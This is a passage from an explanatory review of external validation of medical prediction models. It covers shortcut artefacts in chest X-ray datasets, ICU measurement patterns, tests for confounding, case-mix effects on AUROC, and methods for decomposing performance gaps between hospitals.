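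*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) gives an idea of how well a model can do with more suitable data. Its model had an AUROC of 0.82 in internal validation on patients from a later period, and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three outside datasets. With one fixed cut-off, it detected 51% of the positive cases internally and between 45% and 52% in the outside datasets. It would be a poor test for COVID-19 because it missed about half the cases, but its performance hardly changed between datasets.

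### When a network can recognise the dataset

The large public collections of chest X-rays are still easy to tell apart. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify from the pixels alone which of four collections an image came from (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 or PadChest). They used only X-rays taken from back to front, so that differences in view could not reveal the source. The network was right for 98.5% of images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It correctly identified all or nearly all images from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and 89.7% of those from CheXpert.

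Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to scanner hardware, imaging protocols, processing and text printed on the images. Differences between the patient groups may also have contributed a little. In the data they used, 62.6% of PadChest patients were over 65, compared with 11.9% in ChestX-ray14, and 65.6% of CheXpert patients were men. But every collection includes many men in their fifties, so age and sex alone could not identify the source nearly this accurately. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used the same task and the same four collections, and also applied simple transformations to the images to find out which features reveal the source.

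Source classification cannot establish that disease models trained on these collections use such features, even though Rafferty and Rajan also found large falls in performance when they tested models across the four. The network learned to recognise the source because the researchers trained it to. The same feature helps a disease model only if it also predicts the disease in the training data. If every training image comes from PadChest, a PadChest "signature" is present in images of both sick and healthy patients, so it cannot help distinguish them.

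An experiment by Zech and colleagues shows the difference. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. Only the rate at each hospital varied. For each set they trained a model, tested it on pooled held-out patients from the two hospitals, and tested it again in Indiana:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC | Gap |
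|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.258 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.210 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.104 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.166 |

The images in all five sets came from the same two hospitals, so the model should have been able to recognise the hospital about equally well in each set. The gap between internal and external performance was large when the hospital predicted pneumonia and almost disappeared when it did not.

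Most of the gap came from the rise in the internal score. Between the balanced set and the most extreme Mount Sinai set, internal AUROC rose by 0.160 and Indiana AUROC fell by 0.091. The rise is well established, but the confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730), so it is less certain how much the artefact harmed the model in Indiana. These intervals are also wide enough that the tiny gap in the balanced set does not rule out a moderate one.

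Before pooling data from several hospitals, a team can train a source classifier to predict which hospital each record came from. If the classifier is accurate and the disease is much more common at one hospital, a diagnostic model trained on the pooled data can use signs of the hospital to predict the disease. If the classifier fails, the diagnostic model probably can't do this either, though a stronger network might still be able to identify the hospital.

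### Measurement habits in intensive care

In health records, artefacts can also come from when and how often staff take measurements. Intensive care staff measure some patients' blood lactate every two hours and others' once a day, depending partly on how worried they are about the patient and partly on the unit's routines. The number and timing of the measurements can therefore predict death even if a model never sees the values.

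Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated the two kinds of information by comparing three models that predicted death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. The first model used mainly the latest value of each measurement, the second added how the values had changed over time, and the third also added how often and when staff had taken them. Pike trained all three on 7,762 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess, then tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital and on 43,878 patients from the 204 hospitals in the eICU test set.

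| Information in the model | AUROC, same hospital later | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus changes over time | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus frequency and timing | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Changes in the values helped both at the original hospital and in eICU. The frequency and timing of measurements helped at the original hospital but gave no clear benefit in eICU. Pike's main measure was log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. Adding frequency and timing reduced log loss by 0.0056 at the original hospital. In eICU it raised log loss by 0.0011, with a confidence interval that includes zero. When Pike gave every eICU hospital equal weight, the increase was 0.0034 and the interval excluded zero.

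These effects are small, and even the third model did far better than chance in eICU. The study is informative because all three models were trained on the same patients and tested on the same patients. All three scored lower in eICU than at the original hospital, which could have many causes. The change of hospital was the same for the second and third models, so comparing them shows how the value of the added information changed.

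Unlike the metal marker, measurement habits still had some predictive value at the new hospitals. When Pike trained models on eICU patients, adding the frequency and timing of measurements reduced log loss by 0.0040 in eICU hospitals left out of training. Adding them also helped when Pike tested the eICU models at Beth Israel Deaconess, even after cutting the eICU training set to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that training on many hospitals with different routines teaches a model the part of the pattern that holds generally. The data cannot confirm this, because eICU and Beth Israel Deaconess also differ in their patients and in how they define variables.

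Whether a measurement habit counts as an artefact is partly a matter of degree. A worried nurse may take extra measurements, and because the worry is often a response to the disease, a model may reasonably use them. A fixed schedule of blood tests at six in the morning reflects only local practice. Both habits appear in the record as the same kind of pattern, and a model has no direct way to separate them.

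### Tests that can confirm an artefact

Researchers cannot identify the cause of a performance gap between two datasets from the gap alone, because hospitals differ in many ways. They often look for the cause with a saliency map, or heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues found that heatmaps for their COVID-19 models often highlighted left-right markers, image corners and the patient's shoulders as well as the lungs.

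Heatmaps are useful for finding artefacts that a model may rely on, but they are weak evidence that it does. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the better network's heatmap fell inside the abnormality 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. For that network's positive diagnoses on NIH images, the heatmap's concentration on the chest was no better than chance at separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones (AUROC 0.484). It was somewhat better in Hanoi (0.618), but the network's own confidence was a better guide there. A heatmap centred on the lungs is therefore little reassurance that a diagnosis is right, and a bright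 spot on a marker is only a reason to test the marker directly.

#### Masking the anatomy

If a model can diagnose a lung disease from images without lungs, the rest of the image must contain information about the label. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out the lungs in 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and trained networks on what was left. In one version they removed a whole rectangle around the lungs so that the mask's outline would not reveal their shape. The AUROC was still at least 0.74 for all five diagnoses, which included pneumonia and a collapsed lung.

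The networks may have scored well without seeing the lungs because the rest of the X-ray showed the patient's age or sex. For comparison, Sourget and colleagues fitted simple models to birth year, sex and X-ray view. These models scored only 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), while the networks given images with the lungs masked scored 0.74 and at least 0.85. The masked images therefore contained predictive information beyond those three facts.

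Sourget and colleagues got a more worrying result when they used masked images to test networks trained on complete X-rays. For every diagnosis, the networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs showing. This test is closer to assessing a model that a hospital might use, but the result is harder to interpret. A blacked-out area in the middle of the chest is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to that area itself.

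The same procedure gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Networks trained on photographs from the Chákṣu dataset scored 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc masked, or 0.44 when the mask was a rectangle. However, Chákṣu has only 1,345 images, and networks trained on a larger dataset might have learned weaker clues outside the disc.

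Masking requires only one dataset and can reveal shortcuts no one has thought of. Its main weakness is that signs of disease may lie outside the mask. An enlarged heart is visible between the lungs, and pleural effusion can extend beyond their outline. Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read masked images partly for this reason. A high score on images without lungs also shows only that a network can use information elsewhere in the image when the lungs are hidden. A network given the whole image may not rely on that information.

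Testing on a second dataset helps explain how a network can classify images in which the lungs are masked. If a network trained on masked images from dataset A fails on masked images from dataset B, the information it used from outside the lungs was specific to A. If it succeeds, that information may be signs of disease outside the lungs, a patient characteristic such as age, or an artefact that both datasets share.

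#### Balancing the artefact

Another test leaves the images unaltered but changes the mix of patients. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 sick test patients, 900 of them with the marker, and 1,000 healthy ones, 100 of them with it. The researchers keep all 100 sick patients without the marker and all 100 healthy patients with it, then add 100 sick patients with it and 100 healthy ones without it. Half of each group now has the marker, so the accuracy of the marker rule falls from 90% to 50%, even though all 400 patients come from hospital A.

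The comparison isolates the marker much better than a test at B could, because the scanners, doctors and labelling rules stay the same. The matching in the hip-fracture example was a test of this kind, and the network did hardly better than chance on it.

Testing within one hospital at a time is a simple form of balancing, since every patient then comes from the same hospital. When Zech and colleagues tested their combined model this way, its score fell from 0.931 on the pooled data to 0.805 at one hospital and 0.733 at the other. They could tell from this drop that much of the pooled score came from recognising the hospital.

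Researchers can also exclude patients with the artefact. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is often easier to see on the X-ray than the collapse. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested models that detect collapsed lungs on CheXpert and NIH images, and found that they did worse after the researchers excluded images with drains. A model that detects drains is no use in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have not been treated yet. Drains are common everywhere, so an ordinary test at a second hospital could easily miss this shortcut.

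In the marker example, balancing discards 1,600 of 2,000 patients, and estimates from the remaining 400 are less precise. Balancing also requires that someone has identified and recorded the artefact, so to study drains, the researchers had to label them by hand in part of CheXpert.

The patients who remain after those with drains are excluded may also be harder to diagnose, because their collapsed lungs may be too small to have needed a drain. This could explain some of the fall in accuracy, even in a model that never used the drains.

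#### Inserting or removing the artefact

The most direct test changes the artefact in an image and leaves the patient's anatomy unchanged. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The swap raised the model's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 in the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 in the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280.

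Any edit to an image might change a network's prediction, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the prediction for the positive image as much as swapping the marker did, and only about four raised the prediction for the negative image more than the marker did. They ran a similar test on the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to its top corners multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

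This is strong evidence that the marker and shoulders affected the model's output for these images. It does not establish how much of the gap between Dataset I and Dataset II they explain, since a marker might change a few predictions greatly and most very little. To estimate that, researchers would have to remove or standardise the marker across a whole test set and recalculate the internal and external errors.

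Insertion also requires cutting the artefact out of an image, which is easy for a metal token but almost impossible for the compression or contrast of an entire image. DeGrave and colleagues instead trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back again. The generated images usually changed the classifiers' answers, but the networks had altered the lungs, markers and image borders together. The result shows that the classifiers used at least one of these changes but does not identify which.

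In health records, researchers can test for artefacts by deleting some of the entries. Pike kept about a quarter of each eICU patient's measurements, choosing the same number either at random or so that they were spread across the 48 hours. Log loss was higher with random selection, by 0.043 in the model that used the frequency and timing of measurements and by only 0.007 in the model that didn't. Removing the last 12 hours of measurements, rather than the same number at random, raised log loss by 0.032 and 0.007 respectively. The model with frequency and timing was clearly more sensitive to when staff took measurements. Deleting entries isolates an artefact less well than swapping a marker does, because deleting a blood test removes its result as well as its time, and the result may be a real sign that the patient is getting worse.

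## What a fall in performance can mean besides overfitting

A model's error can rise on a second dataset because outcomes are harder to predict in those patients. It can also stay level despite a fault in the model if outcomes in the second dataset are easier to predict. Researchers can begin to distinguish a fault in the model from a difference in difficulty by comparing the model with one trained on the second dataset.

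### Splitting the gap

Subtracting the local model's internal error, E(B→B), from the gap and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it in two:

E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(A→B) − E(B→B)] + [E(B→B) − E(A→A)]

gap = transfer loss + difficulty difference

Suppose two hospitals each train a model to estimate blood pressure from a pulse sensor, then test both models on held-out patients from both hospitals. These invented figures are mean errors in mmHg:

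| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| B | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The model from A has an error of 5.2 on B's patients, and the local model has an error of 4.0, so the transfer loss is 5.2 − 4.0 = 1.2. B is easier by 1.0, which offsets most of this loss and leaves a gap of only 5.2 − 5.0 = 0.2, so the model seems to transfer almost perfectly. For the model trained on B, the same difference in difficulty adds to the gap.

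The transfer loss is not a pure measure of overfitting to A either, because the local model may exploit artefacts of B. Suppose nurses at B use a different sensor for patients with high blood pressure, and the local model's error would be 4.8 without this clue. The transfer loss would then be 5.2 − 4.8 = 0.4 instead of 1.2, so the other 0.8 came from a clue that exists only at B. The difficulty difference would be −0.2, and the gap would still be 0.2.

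Artefacts in A distort the difficulty difference by lowering E(A→A), which makes A look easier than it is. The internal score rose when Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates at two hospitals, and this calculation would have counted that rise as a difference in difficulty.

If B has few patients, a local model trained on them is likely to be poor, which raises E(B→B) and makes the transfer loss too small. The transfer loss can even be negative if A has many more patients than B.

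### Case mix and AUROC

A correct model can have a lower AUROC at a second hospital because the patients there differ less in risk. Suppose half the patients at hospital A have a 20% risk of dying, the other half have an 80% risk, and the model gives every patient the right risk. Among all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) pair a death from the high-risk half with a survivor from the low-risk half, and the model ranks these correctly. In another 32%, both patients come from the same half and the model gives them equal risks, which counts as half a success. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

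At hospital B the two risks are 40% and 60%, and the model again predicts every patient's risk correctly. The same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. This is 0.20 lower than at hospital A, although the model has no fault and retraining it could not help.

A narrower range of patients can also make a model look better on other measures, as it did on RMSE for Li and colleagues' dialysis model.

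In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) suggest measuring how varied the patients in a dataset are by the standard deviation of the linear predictor, the weighted sum of a patient's characteristics that a logistic regression model converts into a risk. When the standard deviation is larger, the predicted risks are more spread out and the model tends to discriminate better. They also fit a membership model, which uses patients' characteristics and outcomes to predict which dataset each patient came from. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the patients in the two datasets are similar.

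They tried both on a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, developed on 1,295 patients in primary care. In one outside dataset, the membership model scored only 0.56, and the standard deviation of the linear predictor was almost the same as in the original data (1.45 and 1.47), so case mix could hardly explain a large change in AUROC there. In two other datasets, the membership model scored 0.71 and 0.68, and the predicted risks were more spread out. A correct model should have a higher AUROC on such patients, so an unchanged AUROC would suggest a problem with the model.

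### Benchmarks for a correct model

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, turned this reasoning into benchmark values. These separate the effect of case mix from that of wrong coefficients, the weights a model gives its predictors. As Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) describe the method in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, researchers proceed as follows:

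1. They apply the original model to the patients in B and calculate its AUROC from what really happened to them.
2. They replace each patient's real outcome with an artificial one, drawn at random with the probability that the model predicted. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% "dies" in about 30 of 100 draws. The AUROC for these artificial outcomes, over at least 100 draws per patient, is the model-based AUROC. It is the score to expect at B if the model's risks are all correct.
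3. They refit the model on B, keeping the same predictors but estimating new coefficients, and calculate the refitted AUROC.

The difference between the original AUROC at A and the model-based AUROC reflects case mix. If the real AUROC at B also differs from the model-based one, some of the model's predicted risks are wrong for B. The refitted AUROC shows roughly how well the same predictors could do at B, so the amount by which it exceeds the real AUROC is a form of transfer loss. The refitted AUROC is slightly too high in small datasets because researchers calculate it on the same patients they used for refitting.

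Nieboer and colleagues applied the method to 15 studies of traumatic brain injury. They developed a model on one of them, a drug trial, to predict death within six months from age, movement and the reaction of the pupils. Its AUROC was 0.71 in that trial and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in the other 14 studies. Four of them show how differently such results can arise:

| Study | Real AUROC | Model-based AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
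|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The AUROC fell by similar amounts in SLIN and SAP, but for different reasons. The patients in SLIN were more alike than those in the original trial, which accounts for 0.02 of the 0.03 fall, and refitting the model did not improve the AUROC. The patients in SAP were more varied than those in the original trial, so the AUROC should have risen to 0.74, and refitting the model raised it to that level. In HIT I the AUROC was slightly higher than in the original trial, but refitting the coefficients of the same predictors would have raised it by a further 0.07. In APOE the predictors were much more strongly related to death than the model's coefficients implied.

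The study mainly aimed to compare these benchmarks with a permutation test, which other researchers had proposed as a single check of whether a model transfers. The test shuffles patients between the two datasets, develops a new model on one shuffled set and calculates its AUROC on the other. After 1,000 repeats, the p-value is the share of shuffled AUROCs lower than the original model's external AUROC. If the p-value is below 0.05, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two populations are alike, and researchers should update the model before using it on the new population.

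Nieboer and colleagues simulated a validation population in which the predictor varied 1.5 times as much as in the development data but had only two-thirds of the effect. These changes cancelled out, so the AUROC stayed at 0.92. The model-based AUROC, which is the value expected if the model is correct, was 0.96, and the difference correctly indicated that the predicted risks were wrong. The permutation test rejected its null hypothesis in only 1–3% of samples, fewer than the 5% expected when the populations are identical. With only one predictor, the model still ranked patients as well as possible, but its predictions were too extreme and therefore poorly calibrated.

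In another simulation, the predictor had the same effect in both populations but varied less in the validation data. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the model-based AUROC fell by almost the same amount. The permutation test rejected the hypothesis in 18% of samples with 40 patients in each dataset and 39% with 200. The populations did differ, so the rejections were literally correct, but they were wrong as advice to update the model.

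Steyerberg helped to design the benchmarks, and the simulations tested the distinction that the benchmarks were designed to make. The brain injury results are better evidence of the benchmarks' practical value. The permutation test found no significant difference in 10 of the 14 outside studies, and in eight of those 10 the benchmarks indicated that wrong coefficients had a substantial effect.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

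In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2025) argues that how a new case mix changes a model's performance depends on the causal direction of the prediction. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A diagnostic model usually infers a cause from its effects, such as a current heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram.

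In this argument, a case-mix shift is a change in how common the causes are, with no change in how they produce their effects. The argument also relies on a difference between the two measures of performance. Calibration concerns the outcome among patients with given predictor values, while discrimination concerns the predictor values among patients with a given outcome. For example, sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears, so each is calculated from only one of the two groups.

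For a prognostic model, a shift changes the mix of predictor values. Hospital B may see more 80-year-olds with high cholesterol, but each has the same risk as a similar patient at Hospital A. A well-calibrated model therefore stays well calibrated, but its AUROC can rise or fall with the spread of patients' risks, as it did in the two-hospital example.

For a diagnostic model, a shift changes the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The sign's AUROC is 0.80 regardless of how common the disease is. In a hospital where half the patients are sick, 80% of those with the sign have the disease. In a general practice where 10% are sick, only 31% do. A model that learned the hospital's risks would rank the practice's patients just as well but greatly overestimate their risks.

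The proofs need further assumptions. The result for prognosis assumes that the model was perfectly calibrated in the old setting and that every kind of patient in the new setting also occurred there. If the model is wrong about some kinds of patients, its average calibration error will usually change when those patients become more or less common. Both measures can also change when a predictor and the outcome share a cause, as when yellow fingers predict lung cancer only because smoking causes both.

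Van Amsterdam illustrated the argument with simulated patients in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. For prognosis, the patients' average risk was 9% in screening and 33% in both other settings, but risks were more tightly clustered in the hospital than in the practice. The best possible AUROC, calculated from the simulation's settings, is about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in the practice and 0.61 in the hospital. For diagnosis, the share of patients with the disease was 20% in screening, 33% in the practice and 50% in the hospital, but the best possible AUROC is 0.76 in all three. The simulated models behaved as the theory predicts, but the simulation cannot show how often real hospitals differ in this way.

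Van Amsterdam analysed usable data from a public registry on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular prediction models. Van Amsterdam expressed each change in AUROC as a fraction of how far the model's original AUROC was above 0.5, the value expected by chance, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as −0.20. These changes should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, and their variance was about 8.2 times as large among prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

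The comparison supports the theory only weakly. The validations included 16 of diagnostic models, covering 11 models, and diagnostic and prognostic studies may differ in many ways besides the direction of cause and effect. The half of the theory about calibration remained untested because the registry had no suitable data on it.

Real diagnostic models also fit the theory imperfectly. Many include age, which is a cause of disease rather than a symptom. Van Amsterdam notes that in reviews of diagnostic models, sensitivity and specificity do vary with how common the disease is. One likely reason is that patients at a specialist hospital often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

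Even so, the theory helps identify which falls in performance need investigating. For a prognostic model, a lower AUROC at a new hospital is unsurprising if that hospital's patients are more alike, but a marked change in calibration is a reason to look further. For a diagnostic model, a lower AUROC is more worrying than a change in calibration. The pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues were diagnostic, so the large difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH should not by itself have lowered their AUROC.

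### Different labels and different relationships

Performance can also fall because the second hospital labels patients differently. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 5% of patients, and the records at B are wrong for a random 10%. The model will seem to be wrong for 14% of patients, most of whom it diagnosed correctly. A local model is tested against the same faulty records, so random labeling errors add to the difficulty difference.

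A consistent difference in how two datasets define a condition can add to the transfer loss without any overfitting. For example, if A records pneumonia only when a scan confirms it, while B also counts patients whom doctors treated on the basis of symptoms, a model trained on B can learn B's definition but a model trained on A cannot. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled their second COVID-19 dataset before attributing the gap to artefacts.

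The relationship between predictors and outcome can also change. Suppose doctors at B use a drug that halves every patient's risk of death. A model from A will predict twice as many deaths as occur, but it will still rank patients correctly by risk. If the drug helps only younger patients, the ranking will be wrong too. In both cases the model may have learned the relationship at A correctly. Such a change also violates the assumption in van Amsterdam's argument that similar patients have the same risk in both places.

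Researchers can look for changed relationships by refitting the model and comparing coefficients, but this requires many patients. In the thrombosis data of Debray and colleagues, an abnormal D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, multiplied the odds of thrombosis by about 11 in the original dataset and about 52 in one outside dataset. The second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be the same in both. In another dataset, almost nobody took oral contraceptives, so their refitted coefficient of −7.02, with a standard error of 58.62, is too imprecise to be useful for judging their effect.

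Overfitting is hard to tell from a changed relationship in Chekroud and colleagues' study of schizophrenia treatment, published in *Science* in 2024. According to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine, they used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which patients would improve, training models on one trial and testing them on another. They used two standard methods and several definitions of improvement, such as a 25% or 50% reduction in a symptom score. For nearly all pairs of trials, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was close to 0.5, which is the score of a model that gives every patient the same answer.

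The models may have overfitted. Improvement in schizophrenia may depend mostly on things the trials did not record, which would leave the models little to learn except coincidences. Alternatively, what predicts improvement may depend on the context. Trials recruit different patients and treat them in different conditions, so a pattern can be real in one trial and absent from the next. Chekroud and colleagues mention inadequate data, the context of each trial and the diversity of patients as possible reasons for the fall in performance.

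A narrower case mix alone is unlikely to explain the result, since it would reduce a correct model to chance only if all the patients had almost the same risk. A badly placed cut-off could more easily reduce the model's score to chance. If many more patients improved in one trial than in another, a model might predict improvement for everyone and score 0.5 even though it ranked patients reasonably well.

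Testing the model on held-out patients from the original trial can help distinguish overfitting from a pattern that is real but specific to that trial, because the model would succeed on them only if it had learned a real pattern there. That pattern could still be an artefact, for example if one clinic rates symptoms generously and also recruits younger patients. Training on more patients from the same trial should also improve performance on other datasets if the model had learned coincidences, but would do little if the pattern holds only in that trial.

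### Comparing similar patients

If a model does worse at hospital B than at hospital A only because B has more difficult cases, the gap should disappear when researchers weight B's patients to match A's case mix. Suppose 20% of patients at A and 60% at B are over 80, and the model is wrong for 10% of patients over 80 and 4% of younger ones at both hospitals. Its error is 5.2% at A and 7.6% at B. To match A's mix, researchers weight each older patient at B by 20/60, or one-third, and each younger patient by 80/40, or 2. The weighted error at B is 5.2%, so the difference in age mix explains the whole 2.4-point gap.

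When there are many characteristics, researchers need a model to calculate the weights. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues proposed such a method in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, to separate differences between samples from a prediction model's failure to generalise. These methods usually estimate the probability that a patient belongs to one dataset rather than the other, much as a membership model does.

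In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues instead used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's record and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on the development data, it reconstructs the records of familiar kinds of patients well and those of unusual patients badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual a patient is. The developers can share the trained network with other hospitals without sharing any patient records.

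They tested the approach by predicting death within 30 days for patients in the Netherlands Heart Registration who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. Using data from the five hospitals with the most patients (10,693 in total), they trained a logistic regression model on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the test hospital once. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so a lower score is better.

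Ordinary external validation showed a performance gap at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that differences between patients had caused most of it. A more pronounced gap remained at Hospital 5.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues write that a remaining gap may reflect overfitting or a changed relationship between predictors and outcome. Fitting chance patterns in the training data is an unlikely cause, because it raises the internal error too. They suspect a changed relationship. At Hospital 5, 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other four, and weighting raised the rate only to 2.8%. Fewer deaths usually mean a lower Brier score, so the low death rate cannot by itself explain a worse one. The low rate could also be due to chance, since 2.7% of 1,672 patients is about 45 deaths and 3.4% would have been about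 57.

Doctors at Hospital 5 also performed the procedure differently, reaching the heart through the groin artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80–95% at the other hospitals. Weighting can adjust for the route, which the registry records, but not for doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing it.

Dividing patients into subgroups shows where the model's errors occur. Azizmalayeri and colleagues split each hospital's patients into two groups, classing patients as dissimilar to the development data if they were more unusual than 90% of the development patients. The Brier score was markedly worse in the dissimilar group at all five hospitals. That group was small at Hospitals 2 and 3 but made up a substantial share of patients at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5. When they split Hospital 4's patients into ten equal groups by similarity, the error rose gradually as similarity fell, then sharply in the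 most unusual tenth.

Part of this pattern may reflect sicker patients rather than worse predictions. A correct prediction of a 3% risk has an expected Brier score of 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.03, while a correct prediction of a 10% risk has one of 0.09. If unusual patients are more likely to die, their Brier score will be higher even if the model predicts every patient's risk correctly. The two groups also differed in AUROC, which makes it less likely that sicker patients explain the whole pattern, though AUROC depends on the case mix within each group. The numbers are also small, since a tenth of the patients at Hospital 4 is about 200 people, of whom about eight would die at the hospital's average rate.

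Which score matters depends on where doctors will use the model. If they will use it only at the development hospitals, the weighted score is more relevant, and they can withhold predictions for very unusual patients. If they will use it at the new hospital, the unweighted score matters because the unusual patients are part of that hospital's population.

Even with many patients, weighting cannot make up for types of patient missing from the second dataset, and it adjusts only for characteristics that both datasets record. If a performance gap disappears after weighting, case mix is a good explanation, but if the gap remains, the cause may be an artefact, a different label, a changed relationship between predictors and outcome, or an unrecorded difference between patients.

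### Treating every gap as overfitting

Some researchers define overfitting broadly enough to include all these causes. *Associations of Normalization and Regularization with Machine Learning Overfitting in Cross-dataset Classification*, by Deng and Zhang, defines it as "worse cross-dataset performance than intra-dataset performance", so any fall in performance on another dataset counts as overfitting. Deng and Zhang used gene activity and a few clinical facts to predict whether patients had died, in three pairs of datasets covering lung cancer, melanoma and glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

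The lung cancer datasets were TCGA, a large American collection, with 286 usable patients, and OncoSG, a collection from Singapore, with 167. Deng and Zhang ran the test in both directions. These are their best AUROCs for models that used gene activity alone:

| Trained on | Tested on TCGA | Tested on OncoSG |
|---|---|---|
| TCGA | 0.925 | 0.687 |
| OncoSG | 0.599 | 1.000 |

The model trained on TCGA has a gap of 0.238, the sum of a transfer loss of 0.313 and a difficulty difference of −0.075. The model trained on OncoSG has a much larger gap of 0.401, but its transfer loss is almost the same, at 0.326.

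The perfect score on OncoSG probably overstates how predictable those patients were. Each internal test used 10% of the dataset, about 17 patients, of whom about four had died. Deng and Zhang also chose the best result from many combinations of gene-selection thresholds, normalisation methods and models, so luck probably raised the internal scores. Each figure in the table may come from a different combination, so the split is only approximate.

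With more than 16,000 genes and a few hundred patients, the models were at risk of fitting chance patterns, but the gaps could have other causes. Deng and Zhang suggest that the results in the two directions differed because of population differences, since most OncoSG patients were Asian. The label may also differ between datasets. It records whether a patient was alive at the end of follow-up, so a study that follows its patients for longer will record more deaths.

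The definition of overfitting also affects which methods look best. Deng and Zhang report that normalisation, which puts gene measurements on a common scale, increased overfitting. Across the three cancers, combining gene selection with normalisation raised the typical AUROC by 0.12 to 0.28 within a dataset, but changed it by only −0.03 to +0.08 on the other dataset. The gap between the two grew, even though performance on the other dataset improved more often than it worsened.

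The problem is clearest in the lung cancer results for LASSO, a regression method that limits overfitting by shrinking coefficients towards zero. These models used both clinical facts and genes. With all the genes, LASSO had an AUROC of 0.607 on TCGA and 0.620 on the Singapore dataset, OncoSG, so it had no gap and, by this definition, no overfitting. But its balanced accuracy was 0.500 and 0.506, about the same as giving every patient the same answer. After the researchers selected the most informative genes, the AUROC rose to 0.776 on TCGA and 0.680 on OncoSG. The model then counted as overfitted because it had a gap of 0.096, although it predicted deaths among the OncoSG patients better than before.

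## Why the two directions give different results

In the two-way test of migraine models, the AUROC fell by 0.229 when models trained on the first dataset were tested on the second, but by only 0.024 in the other direction. The drops differed because the second dataset was harder for all the models, so the larger drop does not show that the first set of models had overfitted more. On both datasets, models trained on the other dataset trailed the local models, which were trained on the same dataset, by a similar amount. On the first dataset, the outside models scored 0.623 and the local ones 0.753, a transfer loss of 0.130. On the second, the outside models scored 0.525 and the local ones 0.647, a transfer loss of 0.122.

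### Splitting the difference between directions

Write T(A→B) for the transfer loss on B, T(B→A) for the transfer loss on A, and D for the difficulty difference, E(B→B) − E(A→A). The gap for each model is then

gap of the model from A = T(A→B) + D

gap of the model from B = T(B→A) − D

D changes sign because the second model is trained on B and tested on A. If B is the harder dataset, the first model's gap grows and the second model's gap shrinks by the same amount.

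Some researchers compare the two external errors directly, as Tang and colleagues did for chest X-rays. The difference between them is the raw asymmetry:

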